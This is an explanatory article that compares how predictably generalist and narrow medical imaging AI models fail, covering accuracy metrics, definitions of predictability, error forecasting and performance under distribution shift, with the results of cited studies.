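# Do generalist medical imaging models fail less predictably than narrow specialist tools?

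## Narrow and generalist models for reading medical images

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, CT and MRI scans, microscope slides and other medical images, usually to help a doctor find, outline or describe disease. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,400 medical AI algorithms have regulatory approval, that over three-quarters of them are for radiology, and that developers typically trained each one from scratch for a single task. Such a model is a narrow tool, meaning that its maker sells it for one stated imaging task, such as finding wrist fractures on X-rays.

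Developers increasingly start from generalist models, which are meant for many imaging tasks. Whether these newer models fail less predictably than narrow tools matters to hospitals. Every imaging model makes mistakes, and a hospital that can foresee them can send the risky cases to a person or not use the software for those cases at all. The answer also bears on a claim from AI safety research that tool-like AI, which does a bounded task on request and leaves the decision to a person, is comparatively safe to build.

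### From labelled images to "fracture: yes"

In *Assessment of a deep-learning system for fracture detection in musculoskeletal radiographs*, Jones, Sharma and colleagues (2020) describe each step in making a narrow tool that detects fractures in adult bones. Eighteen orthopaedic surgeons and eleven radiologists labelled 715,343 radiographs from 314,866 patients. For each image, one of them either drew the smallest possible box around every fracture that would matter for treatment or recorded that no fracture was visible. About 12% of the images had at least one fracture. The team then split the images at random, using 80% for training and holding back the rest for tuning and internal checks.

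The model itself is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. At the start these values are random and the output is meaningless. During training, a program feeds in a few dozen radiographs at a time, and the network returns a score *p* between 0 and 1 for each, meant as the probability of a fracture. The program compares the score with the doctor's label *y* (1 for a fracture, 0 for none) and computes a penalty:

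penalty = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 for a broken wrist gives a penalty of about 0.01, while a score of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to the next batch. Jones and colleagues stopped training after ten passes through the data without improvement on the tuning images, or after thirty passes in total. They trained ten networks of slightly different design this way and averaged their scores. Some of the networks also scored each pixel, which lets the tool draw a box around the suspected break.

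The tool reports a fracture when an image's score reaches a chosen decision threshold. A lower threshold catches more fractures but raises more false alarms. Jones and colleagues used images held back from training to set a separate threshold for each of sixteen body regions, so that the tool would catch 92.5% of the fractured radiographs in each one. With a single threshold, regions with many fractures would have dominated the choice. They then froze the thresholds, so for any radiograph the tool can return only "fracture present", with boxes, or "fracture absent".

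### Three kinds of generalist model

"Generalist" covers three sorts of model that differ in their training and in what comes out of them.

An adapted foundation model is a large pretrained image model that developers then train further, wholly or partly, for one task. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes the usual process. Pretraining uses images without labels. In one common method, the program hides patches of each scan and trains the network to fill them in. A network that does this well has learned a lot about what anatomy normally looks like. Developers keep the part that converts an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its content. They then use a modest set of labelled examples either to train a small classifier on top of the embeddings or to continue training the whole network.

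Harsy and colleagues pretrained their models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes from 125 sources, then adapted them to tasks that included outlining organs and classifying disease. The form of the output depends on the last training step. It can be a score with a threshold, as in the fracture tool, so a buyer may not be able to tell such a model from a narrow one. DeepHealth's software for marking suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays is built on a foundation model. It has US regulatory clearance, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

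A medical vision-language model learns from medical images paired with text, mostly the reports that radiologists and pathologists already write. Some of these models only match images with text. Training pulls the embedding of a scan towards that of its own report and pushes it away from those of other patients' reports. To check a new scan for a disease, the software compares the scan's embedding with the embeddings of two sentences, one stating that the disease is present and one that it is absent, and converts the two similarities into a score. *Super-Generalist* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) scores CT scans this way. Checking for a new disease requires only a new pair of sentences, so the method can be used zero-shot, meaning without training on examples of the task.

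Other medical vision-language models generate text. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google with four billion parameters. It joins an image encoder to a language model and was trained on data including chest X-rays with reports, CT and MRI volumes, skin photographs and pathology slides. The model receives a CT scan as a series of at most 85 slices, followed by a question, such as whether there is emphysema, and an instruction to end with "Final Answer: yes" or "Final Answer: no". To cover eighteen conditions on a set of chest CTs, the team asked a separate question for each condition. They also tuned the wording of their prompts by hand on training and validation data, so the wording is another setting that someone has to choose, much as Jones and colleagues had to choose thresholds.

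The third kind, a general-purpose multimodal model, accepts images and text of any sort, and medicine is only one of its many uses. Gemini, GPT and Claude are examples. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and text as the output. NVIDIA, which hosts Google's smaller Gemma 4 model, lists that model's training data as web documents, code, images and audio in more than 140 languages, but does not specify how many of the images, if any, were radiographs. When a doctor uploads a scan and asks what is wrong, a general-purpose model can name any disease, or several, or describe something the doctor didn't ask about, whereas the fracture detector cannot report pneumonia, correctly or incorrectly.

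Further training can turn one of these kinds of model into another. For example, Google offers MedGemma as a starting point for developers, and a company that trained it further to grade one eye disease would have an adapted foundation model. A result for the original MedGemma would not necessarily apply to the adapted version.

### What papers mean by "specialist"

The literature has no settled term for a narrow tool. Newswise's *Can Jack of All Trades AI Reshape Medicine* uses "narrow specialists" for models that do one or two tasks, and Zhang and colleagues likewise use "specialist" for supervised, task-specific models. In *ACE-LoRA* (2026), however, a specialist is a medical vision-language model (VLM) whose training data cover a single kind of image. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) contrasts "medical-specialised" with general-purpose models, and neither group consists of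 narrow tools. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) apply both labels to Lingshu-32B in the same sentence, calling it a "generalist medical VLM" and also saying it represents the frontier of "medical specialist VLMs".

The meaning of a comparison depends on whether "specialist" refers to a narrow tool or a medical vision-language model. Suppose an experiment finds that generalists make fewer errors than specialists, and the specialists were medical vision-language models. A hospital choosing between a fracture detector and a general-purpose model could easily conclude that the general-purpose model is better, although the experiment didn't test any fracture detectors.

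### Measures of accuracy

Most of the common measures come from a table of four counts. In this invented example, a fracture tool has processed 1,000 radiographs, 100 of which show a fracture.

| | Fracture | No fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a fracture | 90 | 180 |
| Tool reports none | 10 | 720 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here only 90 of 270, or 33%.

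Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same tool were used in a trauma clinic where 400 of every 1,000 radiographs show a fracture, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would raise 360 correct alarms and 120 false ones per 1,000 radiographs, a positive predictive value of 75%. Jones and colleagues attribute their own tool's low positive predictive value to the low share of fractures in their test images and the high sensitivity they had aimed for.

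All three figures also shift with the threshold. *Deep learning assisted diagnosis system*, a study of wrist fractures, uses the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (0.7 in the table). This gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, whereas a fixed sensitivity target like the one Jones and colleagues chose prioritises catching fractures.

To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the share of disease-free cases wrongly flagged, at every threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one. Suppose a model gives two fractured wrists scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three unfractured ones scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The fractured wrist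 scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect ordering would give 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If every score fell by half at a new hospital, the AUC would stay the same, but a tool with a fixed threshold would start to miss fractures.

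The Dice score is the usual measure for outlines, such as the border of a tumour. It is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the expert marks 100 pixels, the model marks 80, and 60 of them coincide, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. The same formula applied to cases instead of pixels is called F1, and it is common in tests of models that generate text. Sellergren and colleagues used F1 and plain accuracy for their CT questions because the models returned text, not probabilities. A "yes" alone gives a hospital no score to compare with a threshold, although developers with access to a model's inner workings can recover the probability of each word.

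### Internal and external tests

Each of these figures comes from testing a model on a particular set of images and labels. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to call the labels a "reference standard" rather than "ground truth", since experts can be unsure. For the fracture tool, three doctors independently labelled every test image, and the majority label was used. They disagreed about whether 1,265 of the 16,019 images showed a fracture.

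An internal test uses held-out images from the institutions that supplied the training data, and an external test uses images from other institutions. Tejani and colleagues discourage calling either test "validation", with good reason, because the word is used inconsistently. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)* uses "validation set" for the tuning data, while Jones and colleagues have a validation set separate from their tuning set. A doctor may also take "validated" to mean "shown to be valid".

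Images from one hospital reflect the same scanners, patient population and working habits, so a model that depends on some local peculiarity can do well on an internal test and badly elsewhere. The fracture tool's test was internal because the test images came from hospital systems that had also supplied training images, although none of the test images had appeared in training and some came from a different period. Jones and colleagues wrote that the tool still needed to be tested in other health systems.

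It can be hard to tell whether a generalist model is being tested on new images, because pretraining data drawn from 125 sources, or from the open web, may already include public test sets. To address this, Sellergren and colleagues mark the test sets that they did not use at any stage of development. The Gemma 4 page hosted by NVIDIA lists the sources of the testing data as undisclosed.

### Why the field is moving, and what people claim

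The main reason is labels, which *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026), another review, calls "scarce, heterogeneous, and expensive". The fracture tool, for example, took 29 senior doctors and hundreds of thousands of images to cover one task. Pretraining lets a model do most of its learning from unlabelled images.

Narrow tools are also unlikely to cover everything that can be wrong with a patient. One skin test set that Sellergren and colleagues used contains 136 conditions, many more than anyone is likely to build separate tools for, and rare diseases may never have enough labelled examples. Carey, in *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework*, reports a commentary by the radiologist Siddhant Dogra and colleagues, who point out that a radiologist with narrow tools still has to review the whole examination. Generalist models are also attractive because one expensive round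 of pretraining can serve as the base for dozens of products.

Advocates also expect generalist models to be more reliable. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* says they promise better performance across sites, scanners and populations, and *Foundation models for radiology* (2025) claims they generalise better than narrow AI. Dogra and colleagues expect them to cope better with data drift, the gradual change in the images a hospital produces, because they can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, though hospitals would still have to monitor for drift. These claims are mostly about how often a model will be right in a new setting. A model could be right more often while its remaining errors became harder to predict.

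Critics suspect that training a model to be a generalist has drawbacks. *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) warns that common conditions such as fatty liver can obscure the faint signs of rare ones during large-scale training, so that a larger and more varied dataset makes a model worse at some niche, high-stakes diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues object that vision-language generalists often rely on the overall look of an image rather than the lesion itself. Lawal and colleagues warn that models that write text can produce fluent statements the image does not support, such as reporting a lesion that is not there or calling a bowel normal when it contains a polyp.

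## What it means for a failure to be predictable

Hospitals cannot tell how predictable a model's errors are just by counting them. "Predictable" can refer to at least five properties, and a model can have some without the others.

### Five senses of "predictable"

A model's error rate is forecastable if someone can estimate, before a hospital starts using the model, how often it will make mistakes there. The hospital could then plan for those errors or decide not to buy the model, but it would not know which patients the errors will affect.

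Errors are describable if most of them occur in a group of cases that someone can specify beforehand, such as X-rays of children or of limbs in plaster casts. Staff can then read those cases themselves, provided they can identify them without already knowing the right answer.

A model's confidence can warn of errors if it is lower on the cases the model gets wrong, even if the hospital doesn't know what makes those cases hard. The model doesn't have to be well calibrated for this to work. If its wrong answers all came with 80% confidence and its right answers with 95%, the 80% would be badly misleading, but a cut-off at 90% would separate the two groups perfectly.

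The possible kinds of error may also be few and known. The fracture detector described earlier can miss a fracture, report one that isn't there or draw a box in the wrong place. A model that writes free text can go wrong in many more ways. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of errors for general-purpose multimodal models. Radiologists and psychologists developed it by reviewing the reasoning the models wrote before answering. A list like this helps readers look for known errors, but the reviewers could only sort errors that had already occurred, so there may be other kinds. They also worked from single images without patient history, so they couldn't have seen mistakes about how a disease has changed since the last scan.

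Finally, a model is repeatable if the same input gives the same output. A classifier with frozen parameters and a fixed threshold normally does this, whereas models that generate text often choose words partly at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and score it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 if half the runs succeed and 1 if all succeed or all fail, so a model that misses the same fracture every time is perfectly repeatable. Their study concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but the formula would work equally well for models that read images. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only for the warning sense and call repeatability "consistency".

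An experiment on chest X-rays shows that a tool can have some of these properties without the others. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks, both conventional classifiers rather than generalist models, to detect fourteen findings on images from one US hospital. At Stanford Hospital, one network still ranked the films almost as well, with an average AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.86 on the same findings at the original hospital. With its original thresholds, however, its sensitivity to fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to under 1%. The other network's sensitivity to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 50% to 70%. Forecasts of the error rates based on the original hospital's results would have been badly wrong, even though each network could make only two kinds of error per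 finding and would give the same film the same score every time.

### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose two models each misread 100 of 1,000 chest films. In 150 of the films the patient has a chest drain, a tube that removes air or fluid from around the lungs. Model A makes 90 of its errors on those 150 films. Model B's errors are spread evenly over all the films, so about 15 of them are on films with a drain. A radiologist, who we assume makes no mistakes, then rereads every film with a drain.

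| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 films | 100 | 100 |
| Errors on the 150 films with a drain | 90 | about 15 |
| Errors left after rereading those films | 10 | about 85 |
| Films to reread to catch 90 errors | 150 | about 900 |

Both models are 90% accurate, so someone who knows only the overall error rate can't tell them apart. But if the hospital has discovered A's problem with drains, the same amount of rereading removes 90% of A's errors and 15% of B's.

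*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds this dependence into a formal definition. A forecaster assigns each case a probability *f* that the model will get it right, and the outcome *v* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest version, unpredictability is the average squared miss of the best forecaster available:

unpredictability = minimum, over the allowed forecasters, of the average of (*f* − *v*)²

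A forecaster who knows only the overall rate gives every film a 90% chance of success, so both models have an unpredictability of 0.09. If the forecaster can also see whether there is a drain, the best forecasts for model A are 40% for films with one and 98.8% for the rest. A's unpredictability then drops to about 0.046, while B's remains 0.09. B's errors may also follow a pattern that a forecaster with more information would find. But if some of them come from random variation between runs, no forecaster can reduce B's unpredictability to zero.

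### Less accurate but more predictable

By this definition, a model that is always wrong is as predictable as one that is always right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore treats accuracy and predictability as two goals to balance.

It is sometimes worth giving up some accuracy for predictability. Suppose a model C misreads 130 of the 1,000 films, 125 of them films with a drain. C is less accurate than model B, but after the radiologist rereads the 150 films with a drain, only 5 of C's errors remain, compared with 85 of B's. If nobody has time to reread films, B is better because it makes 30 fewer errors. A model that made one random error in 1,000 films would be better than C with or without the rereading. The principle that Rabanser and colleagues take from aviation and nuclear engineering, that failing in expected ways is preferable to failing rarely but unpredictably, is therefore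 too strong as a general rule.

Robustness also differs from predictability. A robust model keeps working when conditions change, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) imagine a self-driving system that detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night. The system isn't robust, but they consider it safer than one with better average performance and random failures, because a person can take over at dusk. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which someone can expect a system to work. A robust model could still be unpredictable if it were equally accurate on every scanner but scattered its errors like model B.

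### Error boundaries that people can learn

A few words are enough to warn a colleague about model A. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) study what makes such a warning easy to learn. They define a model's error boundary as the function that marks each input as one the model gets right or wrong. Users form a mental model of this boundary and use it to decide when to trust or override the software.

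Two properties of the boundary matter in their account. It is parsimonious if a short rule describes it. "Older patients with high blood pressure" is a shorter rule than "older patients with high blood pressure or younger patients with low blood pressure". The boundary is non-stochastic if the model is wrong on every case the rule covers and on no others. A boundary may look random to a doctor because the model uses features that the doctor can't see.

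Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks. They recruited 25 workers for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. Workers inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The rule for defective objects was random, so workers could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong, for instance on small circles.

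Workers earned more when one rule covered Marvin's errors than when there were two, and less as the objects gained more visible features. If Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the rule, workers improved over time, even when it was right about some of those objects. In another condition, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half. The rule was still worth learning in this condition, because accepting advice on objects outside the rule earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), while accepting advice on objects that fitted it lost 13 cents.

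Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for a simpler boundary between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) makes a similar suggestion. In its user study, researchers rigged game-playing AIs to fail in specific situations. Players who understood when the AI would fail made better choices about when to use it, and some could position their own units so that the failure never occurred.

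Both results come from games with deliberately simple rules. A radiograph has far more features than a coloured shape, and a radiologist may not learn of an error for months, if ever. These differences probably make a clean boundary even more valuable in a hospital, but also harder for staff to discover on their own.

### Forecasting errors case by case

Software may be able to find patterns in a model's failures that people miss. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and their collaborators have built a research programme on predictable AI around this idea. They distinguish forecasts by people, by the model itself (through its confidence) and by a separate program called an assessor. An assessor learns from a record of the cases that a model got right and wrong. It can then estimate the model's chance of success on a new case before the model runs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports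 an experiment in which an assessor screened data-formatting tasks for versions of the language model GPT-3. Rejecting the tasks with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures but also lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

Most of this work concerns text. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared successive models from three families. Models that were larger and had more training in following instructions were right more often, and their answers varied less when the researchers reworded a question. But they still failed on some easy questions, so in most areas there was no level of difficulty below which a user could safely stop checking the answers. They were also less likely to decline to answer.

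Early assessors, which predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, were weak for language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with assessors that saw only the text of each question. Most assessors performed close to chance, and the best separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong with an AUC near 0.7. The assessors did worse on a different set of questions.

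Rating what each question demands works better. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) scored 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, and forecast whether 15 language models would answer correctly. The average AUC was 0.84 on familiar types of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A less accurate model was sometimes more predictable. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's o1 84%, but on new benchmarks the AUC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1. The team suspects that forecasts for the strongest models suffered because there were too few very hard questions. The scales don't cover images, so these figures can't be carried over to radiology.

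Some medical imaging researchers try to forecast a model's error rate at a new hospital without having experts label the hospital's images. The method in Li and Kamnitsas (2026), *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, corrects the model's confidence separately for each class, so that rare diseases don't distort the result, and then uses the corrected confidence to estimate accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind usually rely on strong assumptions, a common one being that the mix of images has changed but the relationship between an image's features and the correct label has not.

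It may be easier to forecast which model will do best. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) adapted six image-and-text foundation models, five of them medical, by training a small pneumonia classifier on top of each. Their method ranked the six without using any labels from the new hospital, and put only one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. A hospital could use this to choose a model, but it still wouldn't know how many errors to expect.

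Other methods try to identify the individual cases a model will get wrong. Chapagai and colleagues used how far an X-ray's score was from the threshold. When a network reported a finding, this distance separated correct reports from false ones with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 in most of their tests. Adding heat maps of which parts of the image had influenced the network helped very little. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, argue that confidence is poor at catching subtle errors on familiar kinds of image. They flag the chest X-rays for which small changes to the image affect a model most. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) trains a second classifier on a model's internal representations to predict which tumour outlines will be wrong. That classifier learns from the original model's training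 and validation images, so it may miss failures that occur only on other images.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers need to test generalist models and narrow tools under the same conditions, including the same images, to find out whether generalist models fail less predictably. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose multimodal model, correctly diagnosed 19.9% of cases from images alone, and another in which it correctly answered 59% of image-based board exam questions. Differences this large between test sets could easily hide a difference between two models. The labels also need to be produced in the same way. The networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained had a higher average AUC in Hanoi than at their original hospital, probably because a panel of radiologists had labelled the Hanoi films, while the original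 labels came from automated searches of written reports.

Researchers should also test both kinds of system on the same task. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (2026), a review, warns against treating systems that retrieve images, answer questions and draft reports as interchangeable. For a fair comparison, researchers might ask a fracture detector and a general-purpose model the same yes-or-no question. But the general-purpose model could make kinds of error in a free-text report that it can't make in a yes-or-no answer, so researchers also need to test each system as hospitals would use it.

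Another condition is the amount of task training. If a narrow tool has learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled fractures and a general-purpose model has seen no examples of the task, any difference between them may come from the examples rather than generality. Examples can affect predictability as well as accuracy. *Context Matters* (2026) studies models that outline whatever structure a few labelled examples show, with no further training. For the femur on hip X-rays, the AUC for forecasting failed outlines rose from 0.60 with one example to 0.92 with 32, but for the pelvis it stayed near chance and fell slightly.

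Researchers should also use the same rule to set each model's threshold. The thresholds themselves can differ, because a score of 0.6 can mean different things in two models. Researchers could set each threshold to catch 92.5% of fractures on the same tuning images, as Jones and colleagues did for each body region, and then keep it fixed. If they readjusted only one model's threshold at the new hospital, that model's error rate would look easier to forecast. The forecasters also need equal information about both models. A team that has spent a year learning a narrow tool's weak spots will predict its errors better than those of a model it received last week.

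Researchers have studied narrow tools in working hospitals, whereas most studies of generalist models use test sets. Hospital use exposes a tool to badly positioned patients, old scanners and unusual implants, which a curated test set may leave out. Comparing published error rates can therefore make generalist models look too accurate, although some of their test sets are deliberately difficult and produce more errors than routine work would. Comparisons of predictability can instead favor narrow tools, because doctors have had more time to find and describe those tools' failures.

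## Performance at new hospitals and on new scanners

Before a hospital buys an imaging model, it usually has the maker's test results but few labelled images of its own, so it has to guess how much accuracy the model will lose on its patients and scanners. The average loss at other hospitals is a good guide only if the loss varies little between hospitals. In recent comparisons, adapted foundation models tend to lose less accuracy than models trained from scratch for one task, but their losses vary almost as much between hospitals.

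### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. If *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label, the training data follow a joint distribution that factors in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*)

A shift in image appearance changes P(*x*), the distribution of input images. For example, a new scanner may produce sharper or noisier images of the same anatomy, but an expert would still label them the same way. The effect on a model is hard to predict because it depends on which image features the network uses, and the developers didn't choose those features.

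A shift in disease frequency changes P(*y*). If diseased and healthy patients otherwise look the same as before, sensitivity and specificity stay constant. A hospital can then calculate the error rate from its own disease frequency, π:

error rate = π (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) (1 − specificity)

The invented fracture tool described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, is wrong on 19% of radiographs when 10% show a fracture and on 16% when 40% do. This calculation fails if the type of case changes along with the share of fractures. For example, a trauma clinic may see more obvious fractures, and the tool would then catch more than 90% of fractures there.

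A shift in labelling changes P(*y* | *x*), so the same image gets a different label. *FunduSegmenter* (Zhao, Mookiah and Trucco, 2025) used several public collections of retinal photographs in which experts had outlined the optic disc and the cup inside it. One collection counts an area as part of the structure if three of four experts agree, another averages the outlines of five experts, and a third takes the majority view of seven. Because these rules differ, a model's measured accuracy can drop when it is tested on another collection, even if it draws outlines exactly as before.

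Zhao and colleagues adapted RETFound, a foundation model for retinal images, and compared it with three other segmentation networks. Its average Dice score was 1.3 points higher than the best of the others on internal tests and about 3 points higher on external ones. The comparison is fair because all the models were scored against the same labels, but some of each model's apparent drop in performance on external tests may come from the change in labelling rules.

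### What an internal score leaves undecided

Many settings of a network's parameters can fit the same training images equally well. Training arrives at one of them partly by chance, because the starting values and the order of the images are random. Suppose that almost every wrist fracture at the training hospital comes with visible swelling. One network might rely on the break and another on the swelling, and both would do equally well on an internal test. At a hospital that X-rays patients within minutes of their injury, before the swelling appears, only the first would still work.

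In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification. They trained sets of networks that differed only in random choices made during training. The networks for grading diabetic eye disease performed almost equally on ordinary test images, but their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data.

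Internal accuracy still helps predict external accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many models on ordinary and shifted test sets, mostly of everyday photographs. External accuracy usually rose with internal accuracy along a nearly straight line. Researchers who have measured that line with a few models can use it to forecast another model's external accuracy. One exception was a set of microscope slides of lymph nodes from several hospitals, where the relationship was weaker.

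In the nnFoundation study, Harsy and colleagues trained twelve models to outline structures on 3D scans. They tested each model on seven pairs of image sets, one internal and one from another centre or dataset. The models with the highest and lowest average Dice scores on internal images also had the highest and lowest, respectively, on external images. But five models in between had nearly identical internal scores, from 0.821 to 0.829, while their external scores ranged from 0.682 to 0.727, so a buyer with only the internal results would have had no basis for choosing between them.

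### DINOv2 against U-Nets

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared an adapted foundation model with narrow models on three tasks: outlining polyps in colonoscopy images, tumours in breast ultrasound and skin lesions in close-up photographs. The foundation model was the smallest version of DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million everyday images and no medical ones. Kutlusan and Li kept its original parameters fixed and trained additional ones, equal to 2.7% of the total. The narrow models were two U-Nets, the standard type of network for outlining structures in medical images, and their parameters started at random values. Both kinds of model were trained on the same 1,305 images of polyps, 479 of breast tumours and 2,075 of skin lesions.

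These are the Dice scores for DINOv2 and the plainer of the two U-Nets, which was usually the better one on external images.

| Test images | U-Net | Adapted DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps, internal (average of two sets) | 0.880 | 0.878 |
| Polyps, CVC-ColonDB | 0.738 | 0.769 |
| Polyps, ETIS | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| Polyps, CVC-T | 0.841 | 0.867 |
| Breast, internal | 0.818 | 0.803 |
| Breast, BrEaST | 0.655 | 0.713 |
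| Breast, BUS-UCLM | 0.632 | 0.705 |
| Skin, ISIC 2016 | 0.912 | 0.924 |
| Skin, ISIC 2017 | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Skin, PH2 | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The two approaches were nearly equal on internal images, but DINOv2 did better than both U-Nets on all eight external sets. Some of the margins on skin images are too small to be strong evidence, because when Kutlusan and Li repeated one training run with identical settings, its external score changed by up to 0.013. The eight sets also partly overlap, since all 60 CVC-T images appear in CVC-ColonDB too.

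With more training data, the U-Nets caught up with DINOv2 much faster on internal images than on external ones. Trained on only 119 breast images, the second U-Net was within 0.004 of DINOv2 internally but 0.104 behind externally. Trained on all 479, it was slightly ahead internally but still 0.087 behind externally. A developer who tested only on internal images would have concluded that pretraining made no difference.

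DINOv2 failed to mark anything on small lesions more often than the U-Nets did. It left 13 polyp images and two breast images blank, although every image contained a lesion. The plain U-Net always marked something, and the other U-Net left four polyp images blank. DINOv2 still had fewer very poor results overall. Its Dice score was below 0.1 on 48 external polyp images, compared with 54 and 69 for the U-Nets, and on 31 external breast images, compared with 57 and 60.

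The blank results probably occur because DINOv2 divides an image 224 pixels wide into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, so a polyp that fills 1% of the image covers only two or three patches. Kutlusan and Li didn't test this explanation directly. A blank result may be worse for a patient than a bad outline, because a rough outline can still draw a doctor's attention to the polyp. Although "small polyps" is a short and accurate description of where the model fails, a hospital can't set those images aside for a person to read without already knowing which ones contain a small polyp.

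This weakness was hard to see in internal tests. The team tried seven ways of adapting DINOv2, and each left one to three of the 162 internal polyp images blank, compared with 10 to 40 of the 380 images in CVC-ColonDB. The version the team had selected using internal images left the fewest CVC-ColonDB images blank, but the internal counts could not have predicted that. The repeated training run is another small example of underspecification, since the two runs differed by at most 0.004 on the internal validation images.

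Kutlusan and Li used features extracted by DINOv2 to measure how much new images differed from the training images, but this difference did not predict how much performance the models lost. CVC-T was the furthest of the polyp sets from the training data, yet every model scored higher on it than on any other external polyp set. Among the skin sets, PH2 was about ten times as far from the training data as ISIC 2017, yet DINOv2 scored higher on PH2.

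The size of the loss is also hard to predict from other hospitals' results. On the external polyp and breast sets, excluding the duplicated CVC-T images, the plain U-Net scored 0.142 to 0.248 below its internal score for the same task, and DINOv2 scored 0.090 to 0.180 below its own. DINOv2's losses were smaller but varied nearly as much, with a range of 0.09 compared with 0.11 for the U-Net.

### A smaller loss, but still an uneven one

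Harsy and colleagues provide a stronger test of the narrow approach because they compared nnFoundation with nnU-Net, a program that designs a U-Net for each dataset and trains it from scratch. The version of nnFoundation discussed here, a convolutional network, beat nnU-Net on average across 34 outlining tasks, which none of the earlier foundation models they tested did.

nnFoundation's accuracy also fell less than nnU-Net's on new images. On heart MRI scans from the M&Ms collection, its Dice score fell from 0.882 on internal images to 0.833 at a centre that had supplied no training data, while nnU-Net's fell from 0.877 to 0.801. Averaged over all seven pairs of datasets, nnFoundation's score fell from 0.849 to 0.749 and nnU-Net's from 0.827 to 0.700. nnFoundation's average lead of 0.049 on external images has a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.112, so it is probably real, though its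 size is uncertain.

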